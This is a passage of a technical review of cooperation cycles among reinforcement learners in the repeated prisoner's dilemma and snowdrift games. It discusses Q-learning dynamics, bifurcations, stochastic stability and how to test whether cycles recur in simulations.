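Galla also predicted the power spectrum of the oscillations, which measures how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. A peak at a nonzero frequency indicates a characteristic period. To derive it, Galla wrote each probability as its resting value plus a fluctuation proportional to 1/√B, and kept only the largest terms. After rescaling for B, the predicted spectrum is the same curve for every batch size. It matched the average of 1,000 simulated runs very well for moderate and large batches and reasonably well at B = 10, but failed at B = 1, where the errors are too large for the approximation.

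Small batches can also change which strategy dominates. With lambda/beta at 0.01, agents with large batches mostly defected, but agents with small batches mostly played TFT. Sampling errors probably push TFT above its 10% threshold occasionally. Forgetting is too weak at this setting to do that alone.

These oscillations have a different cause from the epsilon-greedy cycles, which depend on agents not updating the actions they don't play. In a variant of the model, Galla gave less weight to the payoffs of strategies that an agent had not played. The oscillations continued when this weight was moderately reduced but stopped below a threshold, and with a weight near zero the agents could settle on a single strategy. Galla's pairs also kept oscillating when each agent updated at its own random times, so they don't need the joint switch that Compte's Q-learners need to recover.

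### The same sequence in evolving populations

A population can go through this sequence even if none of its members learns. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studied a finite population of ALLC, ALLD and TFT players. Selection spread the more successful strategies, and mutation brought back the others. The population moved from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. For some settings it spent nearly all its time near TFT, although ALLD is the only strategy that is a strict best reply to itself.

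Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, analysed such populations using the same basic payoffs as in Galla's learning model. The two models correspond closely:

| | Two learners | Evolving population |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Each agent's probabilities | The share of players with each strategy |
| What keeps rare strategies in play | Memory loss | Mutation |
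| Source of noise | A limited number of observed games | A limited number of players |
| Amplitude of noise-sustained cycles | Proportional to 1/√B | Proportional to 1/√(population size) |

With the cost of TFT at 0.8, the mixed resting point is stable at mutation rates above about 0.0016. Above about 0.005, it is the only stable outcome. An infinite population would settle there, but a finite one keeps circling it. With a mutation rate of 0.01 and 12,000 players, the spectra from theory and simulation agree almost perfectly and peak at an angular frequency of about 0.05, or one cycle every 126 units of time.

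Bladon and colleagues estimate that such swings can remain large in populations of up to about 10,000, because a weakly damped spiral amplifies the noise. The size of Di and colleagues' population therefore does not rule out noise as a source of its cycles. As the mutation rate falls towards 0.0016, the damping weakens further and the swings grow. Below that rate the resting point is unstable, and a limit cycle may replace the noise-sustained oscillation.

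*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) shows how such limit cycles arise without noise among three strategies: always defect (ALLD), tit-for-tat (TFT) and always cooperate (ALLC). The ordinary replicator equation with three strategies cannot have a limit cycle, whatever the payoffs, and under it ALLD takes over if TFT has a cost. Adding mutation from just one strategy to one other makes a stable limit cycle possible, and this holds for all six such mutations. The population always cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD.

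The limit cycle appears only for some combinations of mutation rate and cost. As the parameters enter this range across one edge, a stable resting point loses its stability and a small cycle grows out of it. This change is called a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, and a version of it also occurs in Q-learning.

### Why equal updating rules out a loop

Logit learners with only two actions seem unable to keep oscillating. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, show that two such learners always settle at a resting point if their temperatures are above zero. Their equations describe the pair with two numbers, one for each agent's preference between the actions. As the agents learn, the area of any patch of starting points shrinks at a rate set by their temperatures. A closed loop would enclose a region whose area stays the same, so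 none can exist. They suggest that the limit cycles reported in an earlier study were actually slow convergence.

The argument is correct for those equations, but the equations assume that both of an agent's estimates change at the same speed. Kianercy and Galstyan acknowledge in a footnote that an ordinary Q-learner rarely updates an action it rarely plays. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* puts this difference back:

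expected change in Q(a) = alpha × p(a) × [average payoff of a + gamma × max(Q(C), Q(D)) − Q(a)]

Here p(a) is the agent's current probability of playing action a. Earlier models left it out, so they describe frequency-adjusted Q-learning accurately but not ordinary Q-learning. With p(a) included, the gaps alone no longer determine what happens next. The model must track all four estimates, so the argument about areas in two dimensions does not apply.

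The correction does not move the resting point. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 1 + x less than defecting against an agent that cooperates with probability x. At a temperature of 1, two identical agents can therefore rest only where:

x = 1 / (1 + e^(1 + x))

The solution is x = 0.227. Gamma does not appear because at rest it adds the same amount to both estimates, but it affects whether the agents ever reach this point.

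### Cooperation that lasts two million rounds

The paper compares the model with simulated Q-learners, using a temperature of 1, a learning rate (alpha) of 0.01 and a discount factor (gamma) of 0.8. In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They soon reached almost certain mutual cooperation and stayed there for about two million rounds. They then entered a long phase in which one agent hardly cooperated, and finally a permanent oscillation.

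The length of this metastable cooperation follows from the logit rule. While both agents cooperate, Q(C) climbs towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If Q(D) is still at 3, the gap is 12 and an agent defects about once in 163,000 rounds. A lone defection then raises Q(D) by 0.01 × (5 + 0.8 × 15 − 3) = 0.14, so the gap closes very slowly at first. It closes faster as it shrinks, because the agent defects more often. An epsilon-greedy agent's rate of experimenting, by contrast, never falls below epsilon/2.

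The slow rise in Q(D) shows that cooperation has not become permanent, even though it looks permanent from the agents' moves alone.

High initial estimates do not always favour cooperation. When all estimates started near 25, the value of earning 5 in every round, the metastable phases did not occur. Such an agent earns less than its estimate whichever action it plays, so it lowers the estimate for that action and tries the other one. This keeps both estimates up to date and prevents a large gap from forming between them.

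### How the discount factor causes oscillation

In another run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48 and all their estimates near zero. The sustained oscillation began after about 70,000 rounds. It develops as follows:

1. Defection earns more, so Q(D) rises faster than Q(C) in both agents. Agent 2 is slightly ahead, and its probability of cooperating falls almost to zero.
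2. Agent 1 now faces a defector. Its estimates move towards 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, which means that it cooperates 27% of the time.
3. Against this partner, agent 2's estimates should be about 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting. Its Q(D) gets there quickly. Its Q(C) lags far behind because agent 2 almost never cooperates.
4. When Q(C) finally catches up, agent 2 starts to cooperate. This raises the value of both actions for agent 1, but agent 1 updates Q(D) more often, so it almost stops cooperating.
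5. Agent 2's payoffs drop. Its Q(D) falls faster than its Q(C), and it cooperates even more. The agents have now exchanged roles, and the process repeats at a faster pace.

The agents take turns being the one that hardly cooperates, whereas in Di and colleagues' population cooperation rises and falls for everyone together. Sustained mutual cooperation, if it occurs at all, comes before this alternation and is not part of the cycle.

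What triggers the oscillation is gamma. At a temperature of 1 and an alpha of 0.01, the *Deterministic Model* paper finds three ranges:

| Gamma | Resting point | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.75 | Stable spiral | Both agents cooperate 22.7% of the time |
| About 0.75 to 0.95 | Unstable spiral | Limit cycle, unless the agents start out identical |
| Above about 0.95 | Saddle | Differences between the agents grow without circling first |

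The change at 0.75 is a supercritical Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the discrete-time equivalent of a Hopf bifurcation. The model has no noise, so the loop is a limit cycle rather than a noise-sustained oscillation.

The threshold can be derived from small disturbances around the resting point. If a disturbance changes both agents' estimates in the same way, it dies out. If it changes them in opposite directions, it grows once gamma exceeds a critical value, which for small alpha is:

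critical gamma = 1 − 4k + (p/q) × (1 + 3k), where k = p × q/temperature

Here p is the probability of cooperating at the resting point, 0.227, and q is the probability of defecting, 0.773. The 4 is how much more a defector earns when the other agent cooperates instead of defecting, and the 3 is the same gain for a cooperator. With k at 0.175, the critical gamma is 0.746. Near this value, the pair circles the resting point about once every 3,300 rounds.

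The ratio p/q compares how often the agent updates its two estimates. If it updated both equally often, 1 would replace p/q in the formula, and the critical gamma would be 2 − k, or about 1.82. Gamma is always below 1, so there would be no oscillation. The oscillation therefore requires unequal updating, as the epsilon-greedy cycles do. It also depends on the temperature. The same formula gives a critical gamma of about 0.64 at a temperature of 0.3, but at a temperature of 10 no gamma below 1 is high enough.

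A large gamma makes the effect of unequal updating worse. If an agent's best payoff rises permanently by 1, the future term adds gamma/(1 − gamma) to the eventual value of both actions, which is 4 when gamma is 0.8. Because both values rise by the same amount, the gap between them is eventually unaffected. But the estimate the agent updates more often rises first, so the gap is badly wrong for a while.

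Agents that start out identical never oscillate in the noiseless model, since nothing creates a difference between them, but they can take extremely long to settle. One such pair, starting with a cooperation probability of 0.9, took 40 million steps to reach the resting point according to a figure caption, but four billion according to the text. In real Q-learning, random choices soon make the agents differ.

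It is debatable whether gamma, the weight on future payoffs, belongs in this game, since considering future payoffs gives these agents no useful information. The paper keeps gamma because it is a standard part of Q-learning, but some researchers set it to zero. With gamma at zero and the other settings unchanged, the simulated agents did not oscillate and ended up near the resting point.

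## Whether the cycles go on forever

A pair of learners that still cycles after 100,000 rounds may eventually settle into permanent defection. Xu and Zhao give the strongest argument for this in the August 2026 version of their paper. They prove that two Q-learners with chosen-action updating and no record of past moves defect almost all the time in the long run if exploration is rare enough.

### Learning without exploration

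Xu and Zhao prove that if the agents never explore, the pair always ends in an absorbing state, a set of estimates that never changes again. The prisoner's dilemma has two kinds of absorbing state. Either both agents cooperate forever, with Q(C) at R/(1 − gamma) and Q(D) anywhere below it, or both defect forever, with Q(D) at P/(1 − gamma) and Q(C) anywhere below it.

One agent cannot exploit the other forever. The exploited agent's Q(C) falls towards S/(1 − gamma), and the agent switches to defection before Q(C) reaches that value, because defecting always earns at least P.

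The pair cannot alternate forever without exploration either, for the same reason that undercutting and rebounding eventually stop in the pricing game without it. Ties aside, when an agent takes up an action and later drops it, its estimate for that action ends lower than it started, because the agent drops the action only after its estimate falls below the other action's, which has not changed.

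### Why rare exploration favours defection

Agents that explore can leave any absorbing state, but some states are much harder to leave than others. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the agents spend in it stays positive in the limit as epsilon goes to zero. Waltman and Kaymak worked out an early case of this for the prisoner's dilemma, with gamma at 0 and alpha at 1, so that each estimate is the last payoff the action earned.

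With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two cooperating agents have Q(C) = 3 and Q(D) = 1. If agent B tries defecting, it earns 5 and agent A earns 0, so both defect in the next round and earn 1. B's last payoffs are now 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates, but A still defects. B earns 0, and from then on both prefer to defect.

One experiment is enough to end cooperation, but restoring it takes a joint one. A lone defection has a probability of about epsilon per round, and joint cooperation has a probability of epsilon²/4. For small epsilon, this gives:

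| Epsilon | Average spell of cooperation | Average spell of defection | Share of time cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 rounds | 40,000 rounds | 0.25% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 rounds | 4 million rounds | 0.025% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 rounds | 400 million rounds | 0.0025% |

Cooperation keeps returning at all of these exploration rates, but the share of time agents spend cooperating shrinks in proportion to epsilon. Only mutual defection is stochastically stable.

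Logit choice can reverse this result, because a logit agent explores less when its value estimates for the two actions are far apart. In the same setting, a lone defection has a probability of roughly e^(−(R − P)/temperature), and a joint return to cooperation has a probability of roughly e^(−2(P − S)/temperature). Waltman and Kaymak therefore find that, as the temperature approaches zero, the pair cooperates if R − P is greater than 2(P − S) and defects if it is smaller. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two quantities are equal, and the pair cooperates a third of the time.

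In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) derived a formula that links the learning rate and the payoffs to whether the agents learn to cooperate or defect as they stop experimenting. According to Xu and Zhao, this work covers any learning rate but keeps gamma at 0, and confirms that mutual cooperation can be stochastically stable under logit choice.

Xu and Zhao extend the analysis to positive discount factors and to games with many actions, such as price competition and auctions. They assume that all experiments become rare at the same rate, which is true of epsilon-greedy exploration but not of logit choice. Under this assumption, only one state is stochastically stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is the state in which both agents defect, with Q(D) = P/(1 − gamma) and Q(C) = S + gamma × P/(1 − gamma).

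### How repeated collapses wear down the estimates

The proof compares how hard this state is to enter and to leave. The pair can reach it from any other absorbing state through a series of single experiments. Leaving it takes at least two experiments in the same round, and simultaneous experiments become far rarer than single ones as epsilon shrinks.

Xu and Zhao rule out the possibility that single experiments lead the pair through an endless cycle, even though cooperation can recover after a collapse. They do this by following the agents' estimates instead of their actions, along a path on which only one agent explores. The worked example from the discussion of unequal updating can illustrate this, with payoffs of 1.25, 1, 0.25 and 0, alpha at 0.05 and gamma at 0.

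Suppose only B explores. Both agents have a Q(C) of 1.00, A's Q(D) is 0.90 and B's is 0.99. B tries defecting, and cooperation collapses. After 17 rounds both agents prefer cooperation again, but A's Q(D) has fallen to 0.75. Q(C) climbs back towards 1.00. B needs 12 more experiments to set off another collapse, which lowers A's Q(D) to 0.68.

A's behaviour has gone through two cycles, but its estimates have not returned to their earlier values. The lower its Q(D), the longer A keeps cooperating while B exploits it, and the further its Q(C) falls. Once Q(C) drops below 0.25, A defects permanently, because defecting always earns at least 0.25 and Q(D) cannot fall below that. B then learns to defect as well.

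### Why the decline can take so long

Only one agent explores along the path in the proof, which avoids a major obstacle. If A explores too, it earns 1.25 each time it defects alone, and this raises its Q(D) again.

In a pricing game, even an unprofitable experiment can raise a firm's estimate for the price it tried, because the update includes expected future payoffs. Suppose two firms both charge 0.8 and split a market of size 1, so each earns 0.4 per round. With gamma at 0.9, each firm's estimate for that price settles at 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. One firm then tries a price of 0.2, which wins the whole market but earns only 0.2. The update still moves its estimate for the low price towards 0.2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8, although charging that price in every round would be worth at most 2.

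Collapses lower the estimates and experiments raise them again, so Xu and Zhao compare the process to a random walk. The pair starts L steps away from permanent defection. Each experiment takes it one step closer with probability p, one step back with probability q, or leaves it where it is. If p and q differ, the expected number of experiments is:

L/(p − q) + [q/(p − q)²] × [(q/p)^L − 1]

If they are equal, it is L × (L + 1)/(2p). The difference p − q is called the drift. For illustrative values of p and q, the formulas give:

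| Drift | L = 20 | L = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 (p = 0.4, q = 0.3) | 170 | 370 |
| 0 (p = q = 0.35) | 600 | 2,343 |
| −0.1 (p = 0.3, q = 0.4) | 12,373 | about 4 million |

With a positive drift, doubling the distance roughly doubles the time. With a negative drift, it multiplies the time by more than 300.

Xu and Zhao estimated the length and the drift from simulations of two firms choosing among 100 prices. They set epsilon at one in 10 billion and used a formula to skip the uneventful stretches between experiments. They measured time in units of 1/epsilon rounds. When both firms explored at random, the average time to reach the competitive equilibrium ranged from 260 to 6.1 billion units, depending on alpha and gamma. Another 7% of the settings took too long to simulate. When at least one firm avoided unprofitable experiments, no setting took longer than about 140,000 units.

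This comparison is strong evidence that unprofitable experiments cause the delay. The random walk is a looser description, because it reduces all the estimates to a single distance and was fitted to the times it explains. But it also predicted times well for settings outside the fitted range.

Raising gamma lengthens the walk and reduces the drift, so the time rises steeply. Lowering alpha also lengthens the walk but increases the drift. With gamma at 0.75, gradually lowering alpha raises the time, then cuts it sharply, then raises it again. With gamma at 0.25 or 0.5, lowering alpha only raises the time.

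### Testing the smooth model's predictions

Banchio and Mantegazza had predicted lasting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma whenever exploration is rare enough, and their simulations seemed to support this. They ran 100,000 rounds with alpha at 0.05, epsilon at 0.1 and gamma at 0.9, and measured how often the agents preferred cooperation in the last 20,000 rounds.

Xu and Zhao repeated the test with other settings. They also measured the last fifth of each run, but lengthened the runs to 500/(alpha × epsilon) rounds, which is a billion when epsilon is 0.00001 and alpha is 0.05. The game's growth factor, g, determines how tempting defection is. A lone defector earns 25% more than a mutual cooperator when g is 1.6, and 11% more when g is 1.8.

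| Change | Smooth model's prediction | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon from 0.1 to 0.00001 | More cooperation, starting from g just above 1 | Less cooperation for g up to 1.6; none below about 1.6 |
| Gamma from 0.99 to 0.01, with epsilon at 0.1 | No effect | Much less cooperation for g up to 1.6 |
| Alpha from 0.05 to 0.005, with epsilon at 0.00001 | Simulations should match the model more closely | Cooperation appears only from g of about 1.8 |

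Separate runs continued until the pair reached lasting defection. When alpha was 0.005, this happened even at g = 1.87, where a lone defector earns only 7% more than it would from mutual cooperation.

Xu and Zhao attribute the mismatch to differences between the two agents, which the symmetric smooth model leaves out. In a simulation, usually only one agent experiments at a time, and the agents' estimates drift apart until the pair falls into defection and has difficulty leaving it.

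The effect of alpha is the most surprising, because the smooth model is exact only as alpha approaches zero. This is probably because alpha was still too large compared with epsilon. Averaging works if many experiments happen while the estimates change only slightly. With alpha at 0.005 and gamma at 0.99, a greedy action's estimate moves most of the way to its new level in about 20,000 rounds. With epsilon at 0.00001, one of the agents departs from its greedy action only about once in 100,000 rounds, so the estimates have nearly settled before the next experiment.

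### Why both theories can be right

Banchio and Mantegazza keep epsilon fixed and let alpha approach zero, while Xu and Zhao keep alpha fixed and let epsilon approach zero. The order in which the two rates shrink matters, so their results do not contradict each other. The proof that learners follow the smooth model also covers only a finite stretch of rescaled time. A pair of learners could follow the model closely throughout that stretch and fall into lasting defection later.

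A real program has a fixed alpha and epsilon. If epsilon is constant, every combination of actions has a positive probability in every round, so the pair of agents keeps returning to every state it can reach from mutual defection. In this strict sense, cycles that can restart after defection go on forever.

The wait for cooperation to recover may be far too long to matter in practice. In the worked example, Q(C) is close to 0 after a long spell of defection, and six joint experiments in a row would lift it above 0.25. With epsilon at 0.00001, both agents experiment together in only one of every 400,000 rounds in which at least one agent experiments.

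The theorem also gives no bound on how small epsilon must be before defection dominates. Suppose cooperation takes T/epsilon rounds on average to collapse into lasting defection, and a single joint experiment, which happens about once every 4/epsilon² rounds, can restore it. The two times are equal when epsilon is 4/T, so if T is 1,000, defection dominates only when epsilon is well below 0.004. Most simulations of these cycles use a higher exploration rate than that, but if restoring cooperation took several joint experiments, defection would be favoured at higher rates too.

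With constant exploration, the useful question is therefore how much of the time agents cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer study this for agents that observe the last round's moves. They find that cooperative strategies can prevail most of the time even if exploration does not vanish, and they derive a boundary that is a good predictor of when defection fails to dominate. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) uses stochastic stability to explain why collusion can persist among agents that form and revise beliefs about their opponents. These results are compatible with the theorem because it covers only agents that cannot respond to the past.

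The theorem also does not cover Di and colleagues' simulation, which has a population of 10,000. It applies to two agents, and it requires an agent to earn strictly less when it cooperates alone than when both defect. In the simulation, these two payoffs are equal if the cost of cooperating is zero.

### How to judge recurrence from a finite run

Waltman and Kaymak ran their own simulations for 500,000 rounds, which seems long enough to settle the matter. One of their games, with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, is Banchio and Mantegazza's game with g at 1.8 on a different scale. Epsilon started at 1 and shrank by 0.001% per round, to about 0.007 at the end. They counted the pairs that cooperated in the last round:

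| Alpha | Epsilon-greedy pairs cooperating, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Only defection is stochastically stable in this game, even though the result for an alpha of 0.05 looks like strong evidence of permanent cooperation. The agents explored less and less, so the count mainly reflects what each pair happened to be doing when exploration became rare. It cannot show what would happen if exploration continued at a low constant rate.

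The length of a run is more informative when measured in exploratory actions than in rounds. In 100,000 rounds, an agent departs from its greedy action about 5,000 times if epsilon is 0.1, but on average only 0.5 times if epsilon is 0.00001. A researcher who lowers epsilon without lengthening the run may therefore conclude that behavior is stable when the agents have hardly explored.

Starting estimates can distort the result in either direction. Banchio and Mantegazza started their agents with estimates above anything they could earn, while Compte started some pairs in a defection trap. A better test would start some runs in cooperation and others in defection. If the two groups still cooperate for different shares of the time at the end, the runs are too short to measure the long-run share. Similar shares suggest the runs are long enough but don't prove it, because both groups may have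 entered the same metastable pattern.

Return times show whether a run contains enough cycles to support a conclusion about the next one. Di and colleagues observed roughly 28 cycles in a 3,000-round check. If each cycle had a 10% chance of being the last, 28 cycles in a row would still occur about 5% of the time. The check therefore makes a high risk of permanent collapse unlikely, but it cannot rule out a risk of 1% or 2% per cycle. Recording the agents' estimates at the same point in each cycle would help, because a steady fall from one cycle to the next would indicate deterioration that is not visible in the actions.

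Repeated runs give more information about rare collapses. Suppose the chance of falling into lasting defection is the same in every round and the average time until it happens is a million rounds. About 90% of runs would then still be cycling after 100,000 rounds. If 50 runs of that length were all still cycling at the end, a researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that the average time is at least 1.7 million rounds, but not that the cycles are permanent. Banchio and Mantegazza's plot of how often agents preferred cooperation uses one sample run for each value of g, so it doesn't show how much the time to collapse varies between runs.

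A long spell of defection is equally weak evidence that the cycles are over. In Waltman and Kaymak's case with alpha at 1, two epsilon-greedy agents with epsilon at 0.01 defect for an average of 40,000 rounds before cooperation returns. A run of 10,000 rounds that began during such a spell would have a 78% chance of ending before cooperation returned.

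## Which games and learning rules produce cycles

A large population of Q-learners does not always cycle in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) simulated 10,000 Q-learners and cooperation died out, although Di and colleagues' population of the same size oscillated. The same kind of agents produced regular surges of cooperation in another game.

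### A population that stops cooperating

Each agent uses its own last action as its state, so it keeps four estimates, two for after it has cooperated and two for after it has defected. In every round, one randomly chosen agent plays all the others, earns the average payoff and updates its estimate for the action it played. The others respond with their greedy actions and do not update their estimates. In the main runs, alpha and gamma are 0.9 and epsilon is 0.02.

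Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets b and the defector gets 6 + b. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when b is between 0 and 2. When b is 1.5 and a share x of the population cooperates, a defector gets 0.5 + x more than a cooperator on average.

Cooperation in this population is temporary. It falls without oscillating to a final level of 1%, which is epsilon/2, the share that exploration alone produces. By then each agent values defecting at 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and cooperating at 1.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.5, whatever it did last.

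The payoffs may explain part of the difference from Di and colleagues' result. Their game with no cost of cooperating corresponds to b = 2, the borderline of the prisoner's dilemma. The difference may also arise because only one of Zhang and colleagues' agents learns at a time, so the agents cannot all react to the same bad round.

### Surges in the snowdrift game

When b is between 2 and 6, the game is the snowdrift game, also known as Chicken. Two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift would each prefer the other to shovel, but either would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Each player therefore does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector.

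Cooperators and defectors earn the same when the share of cooperators is (b − 2)/(2b − 2). The replicator equation predicts that a population will settle at this level, which is one third when b is 4:

| Share cooperating | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.60 | 4.40 |
| 33.3% | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 5.20 |

For a while, the learners' cooperation stays near the level the replicator equation predicts. Then it rises sharply, falls back, stays low for a time, and rises again. These surges raise average cooperation slightly above the predicted level.

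Zhang and colleagues attribute the surges to habits that "freeze" and "melt". An agent that follows its greedy actions settles into always cooperating, always defecting, or alternating between the two. Exploration can melt a habit if the agent finds that another action earns more than it expected. If payoffs were fixed and defection earned more, agents would move from cooperating to alternating to defecting, and then stay there.

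While the cooperation rate is steady in the snowdrift game, both actions earn about the same, so an agent's two estimates in each state move closer together and its habit becomes easier to break. If cooperation then rises by chance from 33% to 40%, both actions earn more than the 4.67 that agents are used to, and an agent that explores may adopt whichever action it happened to try. Since defectors outnumber cooperators, more agents switch to cooperation than away from it. Each switch to cooperation raises everyone's payoff, which leads more agents to break their habits.

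Once cooperation is high, defectors earn more than cooperators. Exploration gradually weakens the new cooperators' habit of cooperating, and cooperation falls back to its level before the rise. A chance fall in cooperation corrects itself, because cooperators earn more than defectors when cooperation is below one third.

This explanation is only qualitative, but it fits what happens when the payoffs change. With payoffs that put the quiet level at 50%, defectors no longer outnumber cooperators, and the oscillation fades. With a quiet level of 75%, the oscillation becomes irregular. Zhang and colleagues also tried a game in which cooperators earn less as cooperation spreads. That game also has a mixed resting level, but cooperation settles there without oscillating. Surges in these two-action games therefore require both a mixed resting level and payoffs that rise for both actions as cooperation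 increases.

The learning parameters change the surges as follows:

| Increase in | Time between surges | Height of surges |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Shorter | Lower |
| Gamma | Longer | Higher |
| Epsilon | Shorter | Higher |

A low learning rate (alpha) or a high discount factor (gamma) makes the latest payoff a smaller part of the estimate, so habits change more slowly. With gamma at 0, noise hides any oscillation. More exploration makes the surge in cooperation steeper but causes the new cooperators' habits to break down sooner. The paper contradicts itself on whether a high gamma speeds up or slows down this breakdown, but the simulated trends are clear.

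In this game, cooperation repeatedly rises from a moderate level and returns to it, but does not collapse as it does in Di and colleagues' population. Chance fluctuations start each surge, which suggests that noise sustains the oscillation, but the slow weakening of habits probably sets much of the timing. The same learners also oscillate in rock-paper-scissors when the penalty for losing is at least as large as the reward for winning.

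### Agents that remember the last round

An agent that sees only its own last action does not know what the others did, and Zheng and colleagues consider this too little information for it to understand its surroundings. Agents that see both players' last moves can retaliate, so their learning can settle on cooperation.

Meylahn and Janssen (2022), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, searched for every such resting point among the 256 pairs of fixed strategies. For each pair, they calculated the estimates that the agents would eventually reach if neither changed its strategy. They then checked whether those estimates would lead the agents to keep playing the same strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, only three pairs passed, and in all three both agents use the same strategy:

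| Strategy of both agents | After mutual cooperation | After mutual defection | After one agent defected alone | Mutual cooperation with epsilon at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | 0.25% of rounds |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | 2.5% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 82% |

The strategies and the exploration rate determine the last column. A pair playing grim trigger cooperates until one agent defects while exploring, and then defects until both explore by cooperating in the same round. A pair playing win-stay, lose-shift recovers much faster, because after a lone defection both agents defect once and then cooperate. This collapse and recovery within three rounds isn't a learning cycle, because neither agent's strategy has to change.

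Win-stay, lose-shift is a resting point only if the agents care enough about the future. A lone defector gains T − R at once and loses R − P in the next round, so the discount factor gamma must exceed (T − R)/(R − P). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this ratio is 1, which gamma cannot exceed.

Exploration raises the threshold that gamma must exceed. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2022) derives a formula for this threshold. In one of the paper's games, with payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.2, the threshold is 0.50 without exploration, 0.60 with epsilon at 0.1 and 0.93 with epsilon at 0.3.

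Meylahn and Janssen also found limit cycles, but only in a simplified model in which each agent switches at once to the best reply to the other's previous strategy. For example, if one agent always defects, the other plays win-stay, lose-shift, and each strategy is the best reply to itself, then each agent copies the other's previous strategy and they keep swapping. Meylahn and Janssen regard these cycles as an artefact of the model and expect them to disappear when the learning rate declines over time.

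### How pairs reach win-stay, lose-shift

A cooperative resting point does not guarantee that learners will find it. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that they can, even from constant defection, if their starting estimates are high enough. The payoffs of Banchio and Mantegazza's game with g at 1.8 are 3.6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. With these payoffs, gamma at 0.6 and no exploration, the learning goes through three steps:

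1. Both players defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. If their estimate for cooperating in that situation is 6, they eventually switch to cooperating.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5.
3. If their estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation is 8, they stop defecting there too. They now cooperate in every round, and this estimate rises towards 9.

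Here the players keep cooperating once they start, and the alternation in step 2 is temporary. If the estimate of 8 had been 6, they would have kept alternating, because they never explore and so would never have revised that estimate.

The theorem is weaker with exploration. For small enough alpha and epsilon, the players very probably reach either the win-stay, lose-shift strategy or the alternating strategy, but the theorem does not guarantee that they stay there. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, cooperation was most common at low values of alpha and epsilon, and it did not occur when players departed from their greedy action 20% of the time.

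The proof also assumes self-play, in which both players use one shared table of estimates. The players therefore always switch strategies together, whereas Compte's learners do so only by chance. Bertrand and colleagues call the self-play assumption the major limitation of their analysis.

Barfuss and Meylahn gave each agent its own table of estimates. They first removed noise from learning by having each agent respond to the exact average result of both agents' strategies. From random starting estimates, at most 40% to 50% of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift. They then had agents update after batches of a few thousand rounds, so that chance still affected what each agent learned. The share playing win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to more than 80%.

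Always defecting and grim trigger became more common at first, then less common. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations dislodge pairs of agents from either one more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. Noise helps these agents learn to cooperate, whereas in Galla's model it sustains an oscillation.

Their results give the fraction of 1,000 runs in each strategy at each moment, so they do not show how often a given pair leaves cooperation and returns. Bertrand and colleagues, citing this study, write that pairs without a shared table alternate between strategies but mostly play win-stay, lose-shift. Cooperation among such learners is therefore best described as a long-lived state that they can leave and re-enter at irregular times.

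### When pairs cooperate, defect or alternate

Two learners that remember the last round can also defect permanently or switch rapidly between cooperation and defection. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, mapped these outcomes for different values of alpha and gamma. Their payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.2 for a lone defector and −0.2 for a lone cooperator. Epsilon is 0.01, and they discarded the first four million rounds of each run before measuring cooperation. Four settings illustrate the map:

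| Alpha | Gamma | What the pair does | Role of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Cooperates, and recovers from a lone defection through one round of mutual defection | Resting point |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Often tolerates lone defections, but tends to stay in mutual defection once both defect | Long-lived state that breaks down and sometimes returns |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Defects almost always | Passing state |
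| 0.1 | 0.1 | Moves between mutual defection and mutual cooperation | Brief state that keeps recurring |

The last setting comes closest to a cycle. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection each follow the other more often than expected by chance. But this correlation is between one round and the next, so the alternation is rapid, unlike the slow build-up and collapse in Di and colleagues' population. Cooperation at low alpha looks fairly steady when averaged over 10,000 rounds.

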